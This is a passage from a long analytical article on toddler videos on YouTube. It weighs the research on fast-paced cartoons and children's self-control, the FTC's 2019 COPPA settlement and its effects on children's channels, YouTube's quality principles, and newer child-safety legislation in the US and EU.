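It's also unclear whether ChuChu's videos count as fantastical. Lillard and colleagues define fantasy as physically impossible events and note that children readily accept animals that act like people, so the dancing cows probably don't count. But Lillard's team also cut a talking platypus out of *Phineas and Ferb* for being fantastical, and talking animals counted as fantasy in the 2025 meta-analysis.

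A bigger difficulty is that most of these experiments tested children's self-control after a video, whereas Johnson was talking about what they learn from it. There is less evidence on learning. Lillard and colleagues cite research that supports her, in which fast pacing made it harder to remember the sequence of a show. They also describe an experiment in which 60 four-year-olds watched *SpongeBob*, watched *Martha Speaks* (a fast and fantastical cartoon designed to teach vocabulary), or read a *Martha Speaks* book. The children learned none of the cartoon's words from watching it, but they learned none from the book either, so the cartoon's speed can't be the whole explanation.

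Slow programmes don't guarantee learning either. Watching *Barney* was associated with smaller vocabularies in Linebarger and Walker's study, and one of the experiments on pace used it as the slow programme. Johnson's advice to strip out distractions is still sensible for videos meant to teach, particularly for children of two and three, who have the most trouble following what they see. But the best-supported harm is a modest drop in self-control just after children aged about 18 months to six years watch impossible events. Hinten thinks the drop is short-lived, and Lillard and Peterson did not measure how long it lasted.

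### Getting used to it

Johnson's worry about habit concerns months or years of viewing, which researchers can't easily assign to children at random. *Associations Between Early Screen Exposure and Neurocognitive Outcomes in Children*, a review covering ages two to five, reports that children with more screen exposure commonly had poorer attention. By contrast, *Exposure to interactive media, but at low levels, is associated with better executive functioning*, which combined 30 studies of 7,740 children up to age six, found no significant overall link between media exposure and executive function. Where a link exists, the child's behavior could be causing the viewing, because restless children may watch more television or have parents who use it to calm them.

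The effect may also be tiny. Lillard and Chinese colleagues surveyed the parents of two- to five-year-olds three times over a year. Each extra hour of television per week was associated with a drop of 0.012 points on an executive function scale that runs from 15 to 45. At that rate, ten extra hours a week would correspond to a drop of only 0.12 points.

Scientists have run a controlled experiment on long exposure only in mice. Christakis and colleagues played cartoon soundtracks to young mice for six hours a day over 42 days, with coloured lights that changed in time with the sound. The mice became hyperactive and did worse on cognitive tests. But six hours a day is a lot of exposure, and mice can't follow a cartoon's story, so the results may not apply to children.

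Hinten's thesis contains the closest test of Johnson's idea in children. She coded the pace and fantasy of the programmes that a group of New Zealand children regularly watched when they were young, then checked whether either predicted the children's executive function later in childhood. Both relationships were weak and non-significant.

Even this doesn't fully answer Johnson, who was partly talking about taste. A child could do well on every test of self-control and still refuse to watch anything slower than ChuChu. Madrigal's two-year-old seems to fit that description, but she was already losing interest in her brother's Netflix shows when Madrigal first showed her a ChuChu video. Habit therefore can't explain why she wouldn't give back the phone.

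## What YouTube owes young viewers, and what it has done

Madrigal's case against YouTube depends on what the company knew. He called its minimum age of 13 "a terms-of-service defense that its own data must tell it is toothless." Malik Ducard, YouTube's global head of family and learning, told The Atlantic that the company had promoted YouTube Kids heavily and that the app had over 14 million weekly viewers. He said toddler videos were also on the main site because families watch together. Ducard thus accepted that small children were watching there, but assumed an adult was with them.

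The app's audience was small by comparison. Madrigal reports that people started a ChuChu video roughly 20 million times a day, so one studio had more plays in a day than the app had viewers in a week. One child can account for many plays, so the gap in viewers was narrower.

To show how many toddlers use YouTube, Madrigal relied on a small 2015 study by paediatricians at Einstein Medical Center in Philadelphia. It found that 97 percent of the children had used a mobile device, three-quarters had their own by age four, and YouTube was popular with device users under two. A small study in one city is weak evidence about the whole country, but national surveys now also show that many very young children watch YouTube. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,054 American parents of children aged 12 and under in May 2025 for *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids*. Among parents with a child under two,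 62 percent said the child watched YouTube, as did 84 percent of those with a child aged two to four. The figure for under-twos was 45 percent in 2020, according to The Voice's *How parents manage screen time for kids, AI chatbots*, which reprints Pew's findings. Over the same period, daily viewing rose from 24 to 35 percent among under-twos and from 38 to 51 percent among children aged two to four.

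These figures don't separate the main site from YouTube Kids, or children watching alone from children watching with a parent. A survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, quoted in beSpacific's *2025 The Common Sense Census* (2025), found that 62 percent of parents occasionally watch YouTube with their children. Ducard was right that families watch together, but the survey also found that 40 percent of children have their own tablet by age two, so many toddlers can watch alone.

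The best evidence of what YouTube knew about its young viewers came out in September 2019, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the New York attorney general filed a complaint against Google and YouTube. According to the complaint, the companies told the toy maker Mattel that YouTube was ahead of the top television channels in reaching six- to 11-year-olds. Their pitch to Hasbro, another toy maker, called it the "#1 website regularly visited by kids." YouTube staff had also reviewed children's videos on the main site by hand to pick some for YouTube Kids. Yet YouTube told one advertising company that it had no users under 13.

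The companies settled, so no court tested these allegations. Still, it's hard to see how a company could make those sales pitches while believing its audience was over 13. Madrigal was right about children in general, although the pitch to Mattel was about schoolchildren, not toddlers.

### The 2019 settlement

Denying that it had young users also helped YouTube legally. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal data from a child under 13. It covers services directed at children and companies that know they are collecting children's data. The FTC alleged that YouTube used cookies to track viewers of children's channels across the internet and show them targeted advertising, without asking their parents.

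Madrigal saw no "imminent regulatory solutions" when he wrote, although consumer groups had filed a complaint about YouTube's data collection six months earlier, in April 2018 (Bergen, 2019, *YouTube Plans to End ‘Targeted’ Ads on Kids’ Videos*). But his main concern was the quality of the videos, which COPPA does not regulate.

Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million: $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York. The FTC's share was by far its largest COPPA penalty at the time. The companies also had to build a system for channel owners to label children's videos, warn owners that COPPA might apply to them, and train the staff who dealt with owners.

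Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, described the company's own plans the same day in *An update on kids and data protection on YouTube*. From January 2020, YouTube would treat anyone watching a "made for kids" video as a child, whatever their age. On those videos, it would collect only the data it needed to run the service and would turn off personalised advertising, comments and notifications. This suits toddlers, who mostly watch through an adult's account, because YouTube can apply the protections without knowing who is watching.

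The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. EPIC, a privacy group that had joined the original complaint, predicted in *FTC YouTube Settlement Fails to Safeguard Children's Privacy* (2019) that the companies' business model would change little. It also cited Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who wanted the order to require a "technological backstop" to make sure that targeted advertising to children stopped, and Senator Ed Markey, who wanted Google to delete the data it had already taken from children and submit to annual public audits.

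The fine was also small for a company of Google's size. Loup Ventures, a research firm quoted by Bergen, estimated that YouTube earned $500 million to $750 million a year from children's videos, so the fine equaled roughly three or four months of that revenue.

Wojcicki promised software that would look for children's videos whose owners had not labelled them, which would partly provide Slaughter's backstop. But labelling is still a weak point. In September 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million over data collected from children watching its YouTube videos, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The main allegation, as Subscription Insider's *Court Finalizes Disney COPPA Order* (2026) explains, was that Disney had not properly labelled some videos as made for kids. If one of the world's best-known children's studios could mislabel its videos, smaller channels presumably do too.

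### What happened to Madrigal's proposals

YouTube has since adopted most of Madrigal's proposals in some form, but nothing suggests that it did so because of him. It was already under pressure from the FTC, advertisers and the consumer groups.

Madrigal's simplest proposal was that YouTube tell families about YouTube Kids. The site had never suggested the app to him, though he had watched many toddler videos. In her 2019 post, Wojcicki announced a campaign across YouTube to promote the app. She also announced a desktop version and stricter entry rules, which had already drastically cut the number of channels on the app. She put its audience at "tens of millions" a week, up from the 14 million Ducard had cited. She didn't say whether the campaign would target people who watched toddler videos, as Madrigal had wanted.

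He also wanted YouTube to pay for educational programmes and for research into making them, as broadcasters had. Wojcicki announced a $100 million fund, spread over three years, for "thoughtful, original children's content". By Loup's estimate, one year of the fund was about 4 to 7 percent of what YouTube earned annually from children's videos. Wojcicki did not mention money for research in her post. YouTube does not appear to have published a full account of what the fund paid for or whether children learned anything from the videos.

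### Measuring quality

Madrigal's most ambitious idea was for YouTube to find good quantitative signals of educational value and use them in recommendations. In July 2019 YouTube changed its software to help people find what it called "quality family content". It didn't warn video makers or explain how it judged quality, so they had to work out the effects from their own traffic.

*YouTube overhauled its algorithms for kids' content amid FTC talks*, a Bloomberg report published by the Daily Herald, identified some winners and losers. PBS Kids and Mother Goose Club gained, and views of *Woolly and Tig*, a British live-action series about a girl and her stuffed toy, rose 156 percent in 30 days. Two channels that Bridle had criticised lost over a quarter of their views in a month, though one of them, Videogyan, told Bloomberg it had seen no major change, according to the version of the report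 in the Taipei Times. Another video maker posted a chart showing a 98 percent fall in three days.

Nathan Laud, a British animator who said he made his cartoon songs only to educate, lost about 80 percent of his daily views. YouTube told him everything was "working as intended". His videos may have been worse than he thought, but without published criteria, no one could check.

Meanwhile, Melissa Hunter, who ran a network of family channels, noticed a surge in traffic to loud, fast nursery-rhyme videos. YouTube said the surge was unrelated to the change. Heather Kirkorian, who studies early childhood at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, watched some of the videos and thought their rapid speech, loud music and frequent text were poorly suited to how toddlers learn. She also looked at what the company was promoting on YouTube Kids and found "Baby Shark" and *Lucas the Spider*. She called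 them wholesome but not educational, and said people were using "educational" to mean harmless.

In 2021, YouTube set out more specific standards in its quality principles. The current version, YouTube's *Best practices for kids & family content*, favours videos that encourage kindness, curiosity, imagination and practical skills, or that show children more of the world. It marks down videos that mainly advertise products, encourage bad behaviour, only pretend to teach, make no sense, stuff in keywords or put familiar characters into inappropriate situations. Much of this second list resembles the complaints in Bridle's essay. YouTube recommends high-quality videos more, and a channel that concentrates on low-quality ones can lose its advertising income.

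This departs from ranking by attention alone, since a bad video can now rank lower even if children keep watching it. But the principles barely cover how well a video teaches. They don't mention pace, and they include a sing-along as an example of creative play, so many of ChuChu's busier songs would probably qualify. The rule against confusing videos comes closest to addressing Johnson's concern about distraction, but it mostly covers jumbled stories and unclear sound.

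In an undated post, *Enabling a high quality kids experience & helping kids creators thrive*, YouTube reported that viewing of high-quality videos in YouTube Kids had risen by more than 45 percent since it began to use the principles in the app's recommendations. It gave no starting figure, no dates and no total for other videos, so the increase may not mean that high-quality videos made up a larger share of viewing. For example, if they had started at 20 percent of viewing, a 45 percent rise would take them to 29 percent with total viewing unchanged, but they would still be at 20 percent if all viewing had grown by 45 percent. The figure also covers only the app, and YouTube itself decides which videos count as high quality.

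The post's examples of channels that changed are more persuasive. Ryan's World, which became famous for toy reviews, moved towards science experiments and other educational videos, and its producer said the principles helped start the shift. This suggests that a popular channel can change what it makes when YouTube gives it a reason to.

### Keeping toddler videos on YouTube Kids

Madrigal's strongest proposal was to ban toddler videos from the main site, so that parents who wanted them would have to use the app. Consumer groups put a similar idea to the FTC. *YouTube Is Considering Changes to Kids Content After Criticism* (De Vynck and Shaw, 2019) reported that YouTube was discussing it too in June 2019, but that a person familiar with the talks thought such a drastic step unlikely.

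In 2026 videos made for kids are still on YouTube's main site, and YouTube chooses which of them to admit to the app. Joseph Simons, the FTC's chairman, also asked the groups whether they would accept YouTube turning off all advertising on children's videos, Bergen reported. YouTube ended only targeted advertising on them, which cost it less than taking the videos off the main site or ending all advertising would have.

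YouTube has since reversed its position and officially let children into the main site. KBY Technologies' *YouTube Kids or a supervised account* (2026), checked on 30 November, describes two options for under-13s: YouTube Kids, or a supervised account, which is a version of YouTube itself that a parent manages. The company can no longer say that children under 13 aren't on its site, so Madrigal's view has prevailed on this point.

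It is less clear whether his ban would have worked. Madrigal accepted that some bad videos slip past the app's filters, but thought this mattered far less than the billions of times children watch videos outside the app. He seems right about safety, but the ban would do less for learning, since Kirkorian's search found the same sort of global hits on the app's front page. YouTube Kids was also unavailable in many countries in 2018, so families there would have lost ChuChu altogether.

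### What the settlement cost

Even the milder remedy had drawbacks. In *COPPAcalypse?*, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied 5,066 popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. They compared 697 channels that had made only children's videos, and 597 that had made some, with 3,772 that had made none. The settlement's rules did not apply to the last group, so the economists used its output to estimate what the others would have done without the settlement. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that all the groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

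The version of *COPPAcalypse?* published in the journal *Management Science* gives these effects for channels that made only children's videos:

| Measure | Change after January 2020 |
|---|---|
| Videos released | −18% |
| Share of videos with mostly new material | −9% |
| Share of videos with hand-written captions | −28% |
| Viewer ratings, measured by likes per view | −9% |
| Views | −20% |

Lower advertising income is the most likely reason for the fall in output. YouTube doesn't publish advertising prices, but one maker of children's videos showed the economists data in which prices had dropped by 73 percent. In 2020, 17.5 percent of the children's channels released no videos, compared with 5.1 percent of channels that made no children's videos.

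Small channels suffered most. In the 2024 version of the paper, the quarter of children's channels with the fewest subscribers lost 36 percent of their views, while the largest quarter saw no significant change. Johnson and colleagues suggest that when YouTube stopped using personal data to recommend children's videos, it recommended popular ones instead. If so, the settlement made it harder for small studios with better ideas to compete with established hits. Madrigal had already complained that ChuChu's slower videos had trouble competing with such hits.

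Some of that loss may be due to YouTube's choices more than to the law. COPPA lets a service use some identifying data to personalise what it shows, as long as it doesn't use the data to profile individuals or target advertising. The economists note that YouTube may have gone further than the law required by removing all personalisation from children's videos. They can't separate the effect of that decision from the effect of losing targeted advertising. The pandemic also began within weeks of the change and may have affected children's channels differently from others.

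It's harder to say whether children were worse off. None of the measures in the table tests learning, and a fall in views is bad for a child only if the videos were better than whatever the child did instead. The authors acknowledge this, and don't put a value on the privacy children gained. But channels in the education category cut back about as much as the rest, and accurate captions can help children learn to read. A regulator who wants better videos as well as better privacy would probably have to find another way to pay for the videos.

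### How much is up to parents?

There is a good case that much of this is the parents' job. A toddler needs an adult to provide the phone, and the adult knows the child's age, which YouTube has to guess. Parents can choose YouTube Kids, where Madrigal found they could restrict a child to videos picked by PBS Kids. Parents' demand also helped make long compilations popular.

Many people hold this view. In *Unboxing Childhood*, Garlen and Hembruff (2021) analysed 1,719 online comments on a talk that Bridle gave about children's YouTube. Parents' responsibility came up 951 times and companies' responsibility 791 times. Commenters aren't a representative sample, but in Pew's 2025 survey, 42 percent of parents said they could manage their children's screen time better.

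Garlen and Hembruff also compare the alarm about YouTube with earlier panics over films and television. In 1917 one American writer argued that mothers, not the film industry, should protect children by organising wholesome showings. By 1996 Congress had split the responsibility between parents and the television industry. It required ratings for programmes with sexual or violent content, and a chip in new sets that let parents choose whether to block them.

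The same division makes sense for YouTube. Parents can decide when a child watches, for how long and on which app, but they can't preview everything that might play next or control how the recommendation system ranks videos.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

The FTC has since tightened its COPPA rules. Freshfields' *A New Era for Child Online Privacy* reports that the changes took effect in June 2025 and that companies must meet most of the new requirements by 22 April 2026. Personal information now includes biometric data such as fingerprints. EMARKETER's *As COPPA tightens children's data rules, marketers turn to context* (2026) adds that companies must be more open about what they collect and give parents more than one chance to refuse data sharing. The changes probably make little difference for a toddler watching a properly labelled video, because YouTube already limits data collection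 on those videos.

Google also agreed to pay $30 million to settle a lawsuit brought on behalf of children under 13 who watched YouTube between July 2013 and April 2020. The National Law Review reported that the deal still needed a judge's approval.

Congress has been considering broader rules. In June 2026 the House passed a package of online safety bills by 267 votes to 117. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that it left out a "duty of care", a legal obligation to protect young users from harm, which senators consider essential. A Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own in August, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Civil-liberties campaigners object that the package goes too far. McKinney (2026)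 wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It*, that it tries to control Americans' browsing and private messages.

YouTube introduced supervised accounts in July 2026 across the Middle East and Türkiye, where governments were pressing platforms to protect children, according to Arab News' *YouTube rolls out supervised children’s accounts to MENA and Turkiye* (2026).

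The European Commission's proposal of September 2026 comes closest to Madrigal's concerns. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, reports that the proposal would ban addictive design features and profiling-based recommendations for users under 18, and require large platforms to show that their services are safe by design. Fines could reach 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue. Consumer and industry groups warn that checking users' ages would create privacy risks.

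The proposal would also stop children under 13 from opening social media accounts. For toddlers, this would mostly put into law the age limit YouTube already had in 2018. It would have the same weakness, because a two-year-old watching on a parent's phone doesn't need an account, and an age check would cover only the parent.
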